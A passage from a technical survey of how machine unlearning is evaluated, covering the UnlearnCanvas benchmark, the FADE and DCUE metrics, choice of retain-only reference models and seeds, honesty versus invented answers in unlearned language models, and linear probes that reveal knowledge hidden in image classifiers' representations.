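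The goal of unlearning in an image generator is usually to remove a concept, such as an object or an artist's style. It can be hard to find every training image that shows the concept, so a retain-only model is even less likely to exist than for a language model. Most evaluations therefore use a classifier to check whether the concept still appears.

### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which every image has a known style and object. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 objects and used a commercial service to redraw each one in 60 styles, which gives 24,000 pictures. (Cho and colleagues describe a version with 50 styles.) They finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the pictures and trained a classifier to recognise the styles and objects.

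UnlearnCanvas uses artificial styles because real ones are hard to score. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, correctly labelled 85.4% of WikiArt's test images, but only 56.7% of the images from a generator finetuned on the collection. With its artificial styles, accuracy on generated images was 98%.

The main score is unlearn accuracy, the share of images that the classifier does not assign to the removed style when the prompt asks for it. If the classifier labels two of 100 such images as Van Gogh, unlearn accuracy is 98%. Retain accuracy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly when the prompt asks for something the model should still be able to produce. The third score, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), measures how far apart two sets of images are in the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower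 FID is better.

Unlearn accuracy is hard to interpret without the two measures of what the model retains. ESD, which trains the generator to steer away from a concept, and UCE, which edits its attention layers directly, both had an unlearn accuracy of about 98% on styles. But after ESD the classifier still recognised 81% of the images in other styles and 94% of the objects, compared with 60% and 48% after UCE. ESD retained much less when Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed only specific combinations, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style. Its unlearn accuracy was 91%, but the classifier recognised only 5% of images of other objects in the same style and 15% of images of the same object in other styles.

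### What unlearn accuracy rewards

The classifier has to choose one of its labels for every image, including images that show nothing. If it chose at random among 50 styles when given pure noise, it would pick the removed style 2% of the time, so a model that produced only noise would have an unlearn accuracy of 98%.

Similarly, after ESD removed an object, the generator tended to produce shapeless images that looked like waves or foliage, and the classifier mostly labelled them "sea" or "trees". When the removed object was the sea, unlearn accuracy was relatively low because the shapeless images still resembled waves. The score therefore depended partly on which label the classifier gave to failed images.

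The classifier also recognises only the benchmark's version of a style. George and colleagues observe that the pictures tagged "Van Gogh" in UnlearnCanvas differ from his paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, and that the benchmark's classifier is poor at recognising his real style. A generator that can still imitate Van Gogh convincingly could therefore be scored as having forgotten his style.

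A high score also doesn't mean that the model can no longer produce the style. Zhang, Fan and colleagues searched for prompts to bring back the removed concepts, and unlearn accuracy fell below 60% for every method. UCE's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50%. They attacked only unlearned models, so it is unclear how often the same search would succeed on a generator that had never seen the concept. In another experiment, they removed six styles one after another, and some of the early ones began to return as they removed more. This is better evidence of leftover knowledge, because nobody was searching for prompts to recover those styles.

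### A generator that never saw the style

Cho and colleagues finetuned retain-only models on UnlearnCanvas without the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh styles, then asked for those styles. For each, the models produced a recognisable style that was wrong but consistent across objects: a broad mixture of red and blue watercolours for Monet, dark browns and blues with wavy backgrounds for Picasso, and a cooler blue for Van Gogh. Three models trained with different random seeds behaved much the same way.

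The unlearning methods EDiff and ESD produced pictures in no particular style. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the methods' training, which replaces the usual response to the style prompt with images generated without a prompt or with style-neutral images from the retain set. Unlearn accuracy hardly distinguishes this behaviour from that of the retain-only model. On Van Gogh, it was 99% for the retain-only model, 98% for EDiff and 100% for ESD.

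Anyone who can send prompts to the generator can see the difference. If a generator can produce dozens of styles but returns a plain picture for every Van Gogh prompt, Van Gogh has probably been removed. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, because an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it. As with a language model's refusals, this matters most after a privacy request.

However, the retain-only models start from Stable Diffusion v1.5, which can imitate Van Gogh before any finetuning, so they lack only the benchmark's version of his style. Some of the blue and the wavy backgrounds may come from his real paintings. The shared starting point may also explain why the three models agree so well. Cho and colleagues read the agreement as a stable interpretation of an unfamiliar prompt, but generators trained from scratch without any Van Gogh might agree much less.

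### Likelihoods from denoising errors

Computing FADE requires the probability that each model gives to an image. A diffusion model can reach the same image through a vast number of sequences of noisy versions, and adding up their probabilities takes too much computation. Cho and colleagues instead estimate the difference between two models from how well each one removes noise.

Take an image x and add random noise ε to it. At noise step t, the result is

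x̃ₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. The retain-only model and the unlearned model each estimate ε from x̃ₜ and the prompt. Call their squared errors eᵣ(t) and eᵤ(t).

Diffusion training lowers an upper bound on the NLL, so for either model

−ln p(x) = L_T + Σ L₍ₜ₋₁₎ + L₀ − gap

The first term, L_T, compares the fully noised image with pure noise and is the same for both models. Each term in the sum is a weight γₜ times the squared error at that step, plus a constant that is also the same for both. L₀ covers the last step to the finished image. The gap is the distance between the bound and the true NLL. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

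ln(r(x)/u(x)) = Σ γₜ (eᵤ(t) − eᵣ(t)) + (L₀ᵘ − L₀ʳ) − (gapᵘ − gapʳ)

where r(x) and u(x) are the probabilities of x under the retain-only and the unlearned model. Cho and colleagues assume that the gap is similar in the two models and that their L₀ terms differ little. Only the sum is then left:

ln(r(x)/u(x)) ≈ average over the noise of Σ γₜ (eᵤ(t) − eᵣ(t))

Averaging this over images from the retain-only model gives the first half of FADE. The second half uses images from the unlearned model and swaps the two errors. One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has the errors in the wrong order, but the formula in the main text is correct. Since Cho and colleagues take the absolute value of each half, consistently reversing the order wouldn't have changed the scores.

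Suppose the sum has three steps, with invented numbers. With little noise, the weight is 0.05 and the error is 5,040 for the unlearned model and 5,000 for the retain-only model, which adds 2.0. With moderate noise, the weight is 0.005 and the errors are 1,700 and 1,500, which adds 1.0. With heavy noise, the weight is 0.006 and the errors are 150 and 100, which adds 0.3. The total is 3.3, so the image is about 27 times as likely under the retain-only model.

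The published weight simplifies to γₜ = βₜ / (2αₜ(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)), where βₜ is the variance of the noise added at step t and αₜ is 1 − βₜ. The weight is largest at the steps with the least noise, which determine an image's fine detail. FADE can therefore change greatly with differences in texture that a viewer would hardly notice. Cho and colleagues use 100 evenly spaced steps, and a different number would change the sum, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

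#### The two assumptions

Cho and colleagues justify their assumptions by pointing out that the two models have the same architecture and were trained on mostly the same data. This argument is convincing for two retain-only models but less convincing for an unlearned model, because unlearning may have trained it to do something other than remove noise accurately, and its gap could be much larger.

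A larger gap in the unlearned model makes the first half of the estimate too high and the second half too low. If the gaps differ by 20 on every image, the first half gains 20 and the second loses 20, so the total is still correct as long as the second half doesn't fall below zero. But if the second half should be 5, it becomes −15, the absolute value turns it into 15, and FADE comes out 30 too high. Reporting the two halves separately, with their signs, would show whether this had happened. A clearly negative half would mean that the approximation had failed, since the true value can't be below zero.

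*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a pretrained diffusion model can give exact estimates of an image's probability. The paper uses the pretrained model to judge how much of a concept remains in an unlearned model's images. FADE also needs probabilities from the unlearned model, and the result may not hold for that model if unlearning has made its denoising less accurate.

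### Scores for three styles

Cho and colleagues removed one style at a time from a Stable Diffusion v1.5 model finetuned on all of UnlearnCanvas. Besides EDiff and ESD, they tested SalUn and SHS (Scissorhands). SalUn here trains the generator to produce a random other concept in place of the removed style, while SHS targets the network connections most sensitive to the forget data. The first four columns of numbers are for Van Gogh. The FADE scores in the retain-only row compare two retain-only models trained with different seeds.

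| Model | Unlearn accuracy | Retain accuracy | FID | FADE | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 108.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Retain-only | 99% | 93% | 49.8 | 1.92 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 78.9 | 327.8 | 334.7 | 341.5 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 67.8 | 209.4 | 180.9 | 176.3 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 59.0 | 216.9 | 214.6 | 213.3 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 102.4 | 149.2 | 171.6 | 186.2 |

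The original model, which reproduces the Van Gogh style every time, is closer to the retain-only model than any unlearned model is. The same holds for Monet and Picasso. Cho and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods move the generator in the wrong direction. This is probably right about distance, since a consistent wrong style may well be closer to the benchmark's Van Gogh than to a plain picture.

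But the original model has not forgotten more than the ESD model. ESD scores badly for the same reason as the refusing language model in the earlier example, and a copyright holder would prefer the ESD model to the original.

SHS has the lowest FADE of the four methods on Van Gogh, but also the worst FID, and its model gets about half of the other styles wrong. FADE on the removed style doesn't measure that damage.

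The SalUn result is harder to explain. Its model still produces a recognisable Van Gogh 74% of the time, yet its FADE is twice the original's. If those images followed the same distribution as the original model's, the remaining 26% would need a FADE of at least 526 to bring the total to 216.9. No method in the table has a score close to that. More likely, SalUn also changed the recognisable images in ways that don't affect the classification, such as fine texture, or the assumptions behind the estimate do not hold for this model. Running FADE on a model finetuned a little further on the full dataset, with no unlearning, would show how much harmless changes raise the score.

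### References that lack three styles

The retain-only models had seen none of the three target styles, but each unlearned model was meant to lose only one. The right reference for the Van Gogh test would therefore have seen Monet and Picasso. The difference is visible in retain accuracy. If that score covers all 49 other styles, a model that matches the original on 47 of them and always fails on the other two would get 94%, close to the 93% that Cho and colleagues report.

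The effect on FADE is less obvious, because the models are prompted with "Van Gogh", a style that neither kind of reference has seen in UnlearnCanvas. But a generator that had learned the benchmark's Monet might borrow from it when asked for Van Gogh, and so produce a different wrong style from a generator that hadn't. The baseline of 1.92 doesn't measure this difference, because both models in that comparison lack the same three styles.

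George and colleagues' test of TILDE, their own unlearning method, provides a rough check. They finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on all of UnlearnCanvas as the starting point, then trained a separate reference for each of the same three styles, leaving out only that style. The table compares the FADE scores, averaged over the three styles. For ESD, it uses George and colleagues' results for the ESD-x variant, but Cho and colleagues don't say which variant they ran.

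| Method | Reference without three styles (Cho and colleagues) | Reference without one style (George and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| EDiff | 335 | 287 |
| ESD | 189 | 200 |
| SHS | 169 | 150 |

The scores differ by 6% to 14%, and not always in the same direction. Other differences between the experiments must account for some of that, so the choice of reference probably has a modest effect. (With the other variant, ESD-u, the score is 254, a difference of 34%.) The original model averages 93 in Cho and colleagues' experiment, well below all of these scores, but George and colleagues don't report a score for the original model against their own references. A direct test would need only one more model, finetuned with only Van Gogh left out, and its FADE against one of the models that lack all three styles.

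### FADE as a ranking of methods

George and colleagues used FADE to compare TILDE with ten other methods. Seven of the eleven methods are shown below. Concept Ablation (CA) maps the unwanted concept to a chosen replacement, and MACE is designed to erase many concepts at once. General retain accuracy is measured on prompts unrelated to the removed style.

| Method | FADE | Unlearn accuracy, styles | General retain accuracy |
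|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 130 | 88% | 84% |
| UCE | 138 | 29% | 87% |
| SHS | 150 | 80% | 30% |
| CA | 152 | 86% | 87% |
| ESD-x | 200 | 70% | 82% |
| EDiff | 287 | 32% | 88% |
| MACE | 67,370 | 100% | 1% |

TILDE ranks first by FADE, but its lead is small. In Cho and colleagues' results, the FADE of SHS varied by 37 points from one style to another, so the top two scores, 130 and 138, could easily swap order with a different choice of styles. UCE ranks second, though it left the style in most images, and SHS ranks third, though it ruined most unrelated images. A developer who picked a method by FADE alone might choose either of them over CA, which did well on both accuracies.

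The table also lacks two scores needed to interpret the 130: the original model's score and the score between two references with different seeds. If Cho and colleagues' values of 93 and about 1 carry over, TILDE is further from the retain-only model than a generator with no unlearning. That would not be surprising, because TILDE keeps the original model's other outputs in their original proportions. When the original produces a Van Gogh for nearly every Van Gogh request, only its rare failures remain, and these need not resemble a retain-only model's output. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* has a similar mismatch. Its target is the images that the original produces without the concept in the prompt, and these would come in many styles instead of one consistent wrong style.

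The accuracy and FADE columns also cover different styles, because George and colleagues average unlearn accuracy over cartoon, Van Gogh and Monet, but FADE over Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet. They also replace the benchmark's classifier with a vision-language model, which answers yes-or-no questions about whether an image shows the concept. EDiff's unlearn accuracy is 32% by this measure, whereas Cho and colleagues report 98% to 100%. The prompts and styles differ, and the starting models may too, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. Still, comparing unlearn accuracies across papers without checking how each was measured could be badly misleading.

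FID has the same problem. George and colleagues report an FID of about 10 between the original model's images and those of several unlearning methods, while Cho and colleagues report 49 for the original model itself. Because FID needs only images, an outside auditor could use it where FADE is impossible, by prompting an unlearned generator and a retain-only model for the removed style and comparing their images, though neither paper does this.

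### Styles that return after further training

All these scores describe a generator at one moment, but developers often finetune a generator again after release. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested whether removed concepts, such as golf balls and the Van Gogh style, stay removed. They finetuned unlearned generators on ten concepts in sequence, including some related to the removed ones. They report that the removed concepts returned, even when the new training used general or unrelated prompts. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) also found that a diffusion model can reacquire a forgotten concept through further training.

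Training on related art could teach a generator something about Van Gogh even if it had never seen his style. If the style returns after such training, that is weak evidence that the generator had kept it, unless the result is compared with a model trained only on the retained data. Training on unrelated prompts teaches a generator almost nothing about Van Gogh, so if his style returns after that, the generator most likely still had it when the classifier stopped recognising it.

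## Choosing the reference model, and cases where it is the wrong standard

Forget quality, PrivLeak and FADE compare the unlearned model with a retain-only model, so their results depend on which retain-only model the tester trains.

### One recipe, several seeds

The retain-only model should differ from the original only in lacking the forget set, because any other difference affects the score. Yoon and colleagues recommend training it with the same settings as the original and reporting how it was made. If the original was finetuned for five epochs and the reference for only three, the reference would be less confident on every question, and an unlearned model could seem to remember the forget set only because it had trained for longer. Leaving out too much data also distorts the score, as with the image references that lacked three styles instead of one.

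Training history also matters. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes language models that had reached the same point by different training paths. During the same unlearning procedure, the likelihoods they assigned to the target text diverged at several learning rates. A good result for one original model may therefore not hold for another that learned the same material in a different order.

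Even with identical settings, retain-only models differ by chance, so testers need the spread between seeds to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Suppose five retain-only classifiers label 88.6%, 88.9%, 89.0%, 89.4% and 90.1% of the forget images correctly. Their mean is 89.2% and their standard deviation is 0.58 points. An unlearned model that scores 90.0% is within the range that a change of seed can produce. A tester with only one of these references would have reported a gap between −0.1 and 1.4 points, depending on the reference, and could not have judged whether it was large relative to the spread.

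A standard deviation estimated from a handful of models is uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, the range that should contain another retain-only model's score 95% of the time extends 5.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with three references, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten. With three references, an unlearned model would have to fail badly to score outside that range.

Scores that measure a distance between two models, such as FADE, need a different comparison, because each model contributes to several distances. A tester could train four retain-only models and four original models, unlearn each original, and check whether the distances separate the unlearned models from the retain-only ones. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the label "unlearned" would be arbitrary. There are 35 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, so the real split would be the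 clearest one only 2.9% of the time. With three models of each kind, there are only ten possible splits, so even a complete separation would happen by chance 10% of the time.

Several originals are as important as several references. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, point out that most researchers run an unlearning method several times on a single original model. They trained 75 image classifiers for each of their scenarios and ran each method ten times on every one. If a tester uses I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the average score has the variance

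(1/I) × (V_train + V_unlearn/J)

where V_train is the variance due to the original model and V_unlearn is the variance due to chance in unlearning. More unlearning runs reduce only the second part. For UNSIR, a method that damages a classifier's knowledge of a class and then repairs the rest, the two variances of forget-set accuracy averaged 38.6 and 22.9 (in squared percentage points). Ten runs on one original give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and unlimited runs would only reduce this to 6.2. One run on each of ten originals gives 2.5.

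The problem is worse for deterministic methods, which always produce the same result from the same original model, so researchers often run them only once. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget data, had an average V_train of 455, equivalent to a standard deviation of 21 points. This high variance appeared only after Lanyon and colleagues fixed an error in the published code. The figures varied widely between forget classes, so they are more useful as a warning against relying on one seed than as a guide to how many seeds a new experiment needs.

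The retain-only classifiers usually varied less than the unlearned ones did across original models. A baseline such as FADE's, which compares retain-only models with each other, therefore doesn't show how much the unlearned model's score would change if unlearning started from a different original model. There is little excuse for not measuring this on TOFU, where finetuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama took about ten minutes.

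Developers can also overfit a method to a single reference. If they choose the learning rate and stopping point by distance to one retain-only model, they partly tune the method to match that model's chance quirks, such as the 30% probability that one of Cho and colleagues' models gave to "a professional videographer". Using a different reference for the final score avoids this.

### When no retain-only model exists

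Retraining a large pretrained model several times to check a deletion is impractical. Yoon and colleagues suggest three substitutes, provided that developers say what each one approximates. Developers can repeat only the finetuning, if that is where the forget data was introduced, run the whole experiment on a smaller model, or use the last checkpoint saved before training on the forget data.

TOFU fine-tunes its reference model on only the retain set, which works well if the pretraining data didn't contain the same material as the forget set. A smaller reference model probably memorises less, so it may understate how much the large model has to forget. A copy saved before the model learned the forget set also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards, which is probably why TOFU's pretrained model failed the forget quality test on the 10% set.

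Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, try to correct for the missing training. Their method, Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), compares the unlearned model with the public base model from which finetuning started. It also needs a validation set of similar questions and answers that the developer left out of finetuning.

1. GPT-4o mini reduces each correct answer to its core words. "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" becomes "civil" and "engineer". In a manual check of 200 answers from each set, the extraction was right 97% of the time for the forget set and 96% for the validation set.
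2. The tester records the probability that each model gives to every core token, on both sets.
3. The tester computes the KS gap between the two models' probabilities, once for the forget set (S_f) and once for the validation set (S_v).
4. The corrected gap is S_f − min(S_v, S_f), so it can't fall below zero.
5. The KS formula turns the corrected gap into a p-value, with the number of core tokens as the sample size. A high value counts as good forgetting.

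Suppose S_f is 0.30 and S_v is 0.22. The unlearned model has never seen the validation questions, so the gap of 0.22 must come from what it learned about such questions in general during finetuning. The remaining 0.08 may be memory of the forget set. With 400 core tokens, the p-value is 0.15 and the model passes.

#### Results

Miao and colleagues checked the correction on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, using 100 different validation sets of 400 questions each. For the original model and for a retain-only model, they compared the corrected p-values with those obtained directly from a retain-only model. The two agreed in all but one of 200 trials with Phi and in every trial with Llama. But these are the two easiest cases, since the original model has forgotten nothing and the retain-only model was never trained on the data to be forgotten, and evaluators mostly need to judge models in between.

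Miao and colleagues then scored six unlearning methods, and none came close to passing. With Llama and 10% of the data to forget, the original model scored 1.0 × 10⁻³³ and the retain-only model 1.0. The best method, a simplified form of NPO called SimNPO, scored 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰. They list this as 1,360 times the original's score, but under the KS formula the gap had shrunk by only about 5%. NPO itself scored 4.4 × 10⁻³¹, although Mekala and colleagues report a passing forget quality for it on TOFU's 10% set. The two teams used different training settings, so this contrast can't show which metric is right.

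DCUE also stayed perfectly stable when Miao and colleagues took a retain-only model and trained it on new data or made it unlearn other questions. After the extra unlearning, forget quality fell to 0.37 for Phi and 0.46 for Llama. They count this as poor robustness, but both values are far above 0.05, so the verdict didn't change. Part of DCUE's stability comes from step 4, which sets the corrected gap to zero and the score to exactly 1 whenever the forget-set gap is no larger than the validation gap.

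#### The assumption behind the correction

The method assumes that finetuning on the retain set changes a model's answers to the validation questions as much as its answers to forget-set questions it has never seen. This almost certainly holds in TOFU, where GPT-4 wrote all the fictional author profiles to the same plan. It is doubtful when the request is to forget an unusual patient or a document unlike the rest. Miao and colleagues say that the validation and forget distributions need not match strictly, but they drew their random validation sets from the same pool of finetuning data.

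The subtraction is also a problem, because two models can have the same KS gap from the base model and still differ from each other. Suppose 50% of the core-token probabilities are below 0.1 in the base model, 30% in a retain-only model, and 70% in an unlearned model that gives unusually low probabilities to the right words. If each pair of distributions differs most at that threshold, the base model is 0.2 away from each of the others, but they are 0.4 away from each other. If the validation gap is also 0.2, the corrected gap is zero and the unlearned model gets a perfect score. In general, when the validation gap correctly estimates the distance between the base and retain-only models, the corrected gap is the smallest possible value of the true gap between the unlearned and retain-only models. DCUE can therefore detect that a model still remembers the material, but a passing score is weak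 evidence that the model matches the retain-only one.

A model that unlearning has ruined could also pass, since its probabilities would be equally low on both sets and the gaps would cancel. DCUE therefore needs to be paired with a check of general ability, as forget quality does. An outside evaluator also has to trust the developer's claim that the validation set was kept out of training. If the model had trained on it, S_v would be too large and would cancel too much of the forget-set gap.

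DCUE doesn't work for pretraining data, because the base model has seen them. Miao and colleagues argue that such data are mostly public and rarely lead to deletion requests, but the newspapers sued over the use of published articles. If developers can't find a reasonable substitute for the retain-only model, Yoon and colleagues say they should claim only that the model no longer discloses the material, which is a weaker claim but one they can test.

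### Removing examples and removing knowledge

Yoon and colleagues defend the retain-only model as the right standard with the example of a company that trains a model on worked mathematical solutions, copied without authorisation from another company's model, and later has to remove them. If the model refuses to repeat those solutions but still solves new problems better because of them, the company still benefits from the data. The company needs a model trained without the solutions to know how much of the ability to remove. The same standard protects people who ask for deletion, because nobody can detect that data was removed if the unlearned model completely matches the retain-only model.

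But matching a retain-only model may require almost no change. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) explains this with the memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gives an example its training label if the example was in the training data, minus that probability if it wasn't. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the two probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.96, a score of 0.01. For a cat mislabelled as a chair, they might be 0.95 and 0.01, a score of 0.94. Removing the ordinary photograph from the training data would barely change the model, because it can learn to recognise cats from other pictures.

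Triantafillou and colleagues call removing particular examples "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. The reference for unlearning in this sense is a model trained without any example of the concept, which often can't be built because nobody can list all the examples. The distinction affects the choice of test. If a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge, a failed membership attack on the listed documents is little evidence of success, since the model may have learned the same things from unlisted ones.

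They apply the distinction to the finding that NPO suppresses a trained sentence while rephrasings of it become more likely. They think this may not be a failure of NPO, because it is unclear whether NPO is meant to remove more than that sentence. That seems too generous, because in the experiments by Li and colleagues, a retrained model's answers were further from the original facts than NPO's were, so NPO fell short of the narrower goal too.

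In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect removal isn't enough to control what a model can do. Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows that a tiger is a big striped cat and that a zebra is also big and striped. The developer removes the concept of a tiger completely but has to keep "big", "striped" and "cat" for other uses. A user can then describe a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about it as if it had never forgotten tigers. A retain-only model has the same weakness, so an unlearning method that meets that standard would have it too.

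Shumailov and colleagues support their claim with an argument rather than an experiment, and they apply it only to content that a developer wants to forbid, not to privacy. The argument is stronger when the missing information is easier to derive. A model may be able to derive much of a recipe for an explosive from general chemistry once the user has described the goal. But it cannot derive a stranger's phone number from general knowledge, and a user who could supply the number in the prompt would not need to ask for it.

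A retain-only model may also state a fact from a deleted document without help from the user, if a news report in the retain set mentions it. Yoon and colleagues accept this because the model learned the fact from data it was allowed to use. The person who asked for the deletion may still consider it a failure.

### Made-up answers, admissions and refusals

When a retain-only model in TOFU lacks information about someone's job, it generates a made-up one. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning was never meant to guarantee factual accuracy. That is true, but it won't satisfy a developer whose model now generates made-up jobs for real people.

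*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes honesty as a further requirement. An honest model recognises what it doesn't know and says so consistently, even when someone rephrases the question or asks a follow-up. An earlier version of the paper reports tests of eight unlearning methods, most of which failed. In multiple-choice tests, models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods appeared good at selecting "I don't know" because they strongly avoided the letters of the other options. Putting "I don't know" under one of those letters would be a simple control. RMU came closest to honesty, though its answers were still inconsistent. The later version builds on RMU by steering the model's internal activations towards a pattern associated with refusal.

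Saying "I don't know" is honest only if the model doesn't know the answer. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the DPO model claimed ignorance in some samples and gave the true answer in others. A test of honesty therefore has to establish that the knowledge is gone before counting "I don't know" as honest.

Mekala and colleagues take the opposite approach with Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO). They show the original model a question and its true answer, and ask it to write plausible answers with different facts. They then use a form of DPO to make the model favour these invented answers over the true one, while continuing to train it on the retain set. They reason that a refusal is very unlike what the model would normally say about an author, so training it to refuse takes larger changes to the weights and can damage the model.

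On TOFU's 10% set, a language model judged 86% of AltPO's answers coherent and consistent with the question, compared with 65% for a model trained to refuse. A gibberish detector's scores for AltPO matched those for a retain-only model (p = 0.92), but its scores for the refusing model did not (p close to zero). On the 1% set, the language model judged all of the refusing model's answers coherent and consistent, but their detector scores still differed from those of a retain-only model (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶).

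AltPO is clearly the better method if the goal is to resemble an ignorant model, but it is worse for honesty because it trains a model to state falsehoods. Mekala and colleagues recognise this danger and train on several invented answers per question. A model trained on only one might call someone's father a dentist every time. A model trained on five might give each about 20% of the time, and a separate filter could hold back answers the model is this unsure about. That may be enough for invented authors, but for a real person, even an occasional false claim about a crime or an illness could do more harm than the fact that was removed.

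Whether honesty conflicts with matching a retain-only model depends partly on how the models are trained. TOFU's retain-only models guess because their finetuning data consisted of confident answers about authors. If a developer also trained the original and retain-only models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, the reference would give that answer about the forgotten people. An unlearned model could then match the reference and be honest, and its answer wouldn't reveal a deletion because it would answer the same way about any unfamiliar person. An evaluator could test this by asking about both forgotten and newly invented people and comparing how often the model answers "I don't know".

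Safety calls for a different standard. A developer who wants a model to withhold instructions for a weapon has no reason to prefer a plausible guess to a refusal, and a guess based on sound chemistry could be partly right. However, Shumailov and colleagues warn that a malicious user can infer from a refusal that a recipe is worth pursuing. They conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and outputs, but they expect these filters to be imperfect too.

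Copyright is harder to place. Triantafillou and colleagues count the removal of specified copyrighted sentences as untraining and the removal of an artistic style as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, the slides for their position paper, pair copyright takedowns with suppression, which only makes a text less likely to appear. The choice should depend on the complaint. Suppression may be enough if the objection is that a model reproduces a novel, as long as it withstands attempts to extract the text. It doesn't address an objection to training on the novel at all, because it leaves the benefit of that training in place.

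| Purpose | Suitable standard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: remove a person's records | Several retain-only models, trained to admit ignorance if the deployed model should | The same facts may appear in the retain set |
| Copyright: stop reproducing a work | No more reproduction than from a model trained without the work, even under attack | Quotations elsewhere may have taught the model some passages |
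| Copyright: undo training on a work | Retain-only models, compared on new tasks as well as on the text | Such models rarely exist for pretraining data |
| Safety: withhold a dangerous ability | Refusal, and little success for attackers who supply missing facts | The model may derive the answer from knowledge it has to keep |

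## Testing for knowledge that outputs do not show

FADE, forget quality and PrivLeak all measure a model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns to texts. A model could pass such a test and still hold the data it was meant to forget. This has happened in small experiments, where a language model whose outputs had come to match a retain-only model's almost perfectly still relearned the removed material faster than that model did. Tests for hidden knowledge either examine a model's internal calculations or train it a little further to see how quickly the material returns. Both can raise false alarms, because retain-only models often show some of the same signs.

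### What the final layer ignores

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, called the layer's representation of the input. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the representation just before the final layer has 512 numbers. The final layer uses a different set of weights for each class to compute a weighted sum of these numbers, and the class with the highest sum is the predicted label.

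In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that two networks can have identical outputs but different representations. Suppose the last representation has three numbers and the final layer gives the third a weight of zero. An unlearned model could match a retain-only model on the first two and set the third to 1 for every forgotten record and to 0 for everything else. The outputs would be the same, but anyone with the weights could use the third number to identify the forget set. With 512 numbers and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the class scores and could hold such traces. The proof doesn't show that real unlearning methods leave them.

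Hidden traces matter mainly if someone can look inside the model. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough when outsiders can only send queries. Those tests are not enough if a developer releases the weights, lets customers use the representations, or keeps training the model.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests how easily classes can be recognised from a network's representations. The tester replaces the final layer, freezes the rest of the network, and trains the new layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one. If the new layer recognises the forgotten class well, the frozen layers still separate that class from the others.

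Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removed whole classes from image classifiers and then tested the classifiers with probes. After training on random labels, a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised none of the test images in the removed class, but a probe recognised 92.5% of them. The table gives the probe's accuracy on removed classes for some of the models. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to agree with it on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.

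| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 1 class removed | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retain-only | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Gradient difference | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

The retain-only model was never trained on the removed CIFAR-10 class, yet the probe correctly identifies 77% of that class's images. Features that a network learns from other classes also help to separate this one, and the probe trains on thousands of labelled examples of it. The random-label model scores 15 points higher than the retain-only model, and only this excess is evidence of leftover knowledge. The other two methods show no excess.

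On CIFAR-100, the probe does better with the retain-only model than with the original, so it gives no sign of leftover knowledge in any of the unlearned models. These figures are noisy because the removed class has only 100 test images. Tiny-ImageNet provides much stronger evidence of leftover knowledge, since the probe recognises only 30% of the removed images with the retain-only model but more than 54% with every unlearned model, including four not listed here.

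In another experiment, which needed no probe, Gao and colleagues ran the same unlearning methods but let them change only the final layer. With gradient difference, accuracy was then 0% on the removed CIFAR-10 class and 93.1% on the others, compared with 0% and 92.9% when the method could change the whole network. The accuracy scores did not show that all the layers below the last were still exactly those of the original model.

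They explain this by the geometry of a well-trained classifier, in which the weights for each class point towards the average representation of its images. Unlearning mostly turns the forgotten class's weights away from that average and leaves the images' representations clustered where they were. Their remedy ties each class's weights to its average representation, so that a method can't succeed by moving the weights alone. With this change, the probe's accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class fell to 31% for UNSIR, below the retain-only model's 77%.

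Gao and colleagues count lower probe accuracy as better, even below the retain-only level. This scoring suits someone who wants to erase a concept, but by the retain-only standard, accuracy below that level is an overshoot. In its ordinary outputs, the same model labelled 13% of the removed class correctly, whereas a retain-only model gets none right.

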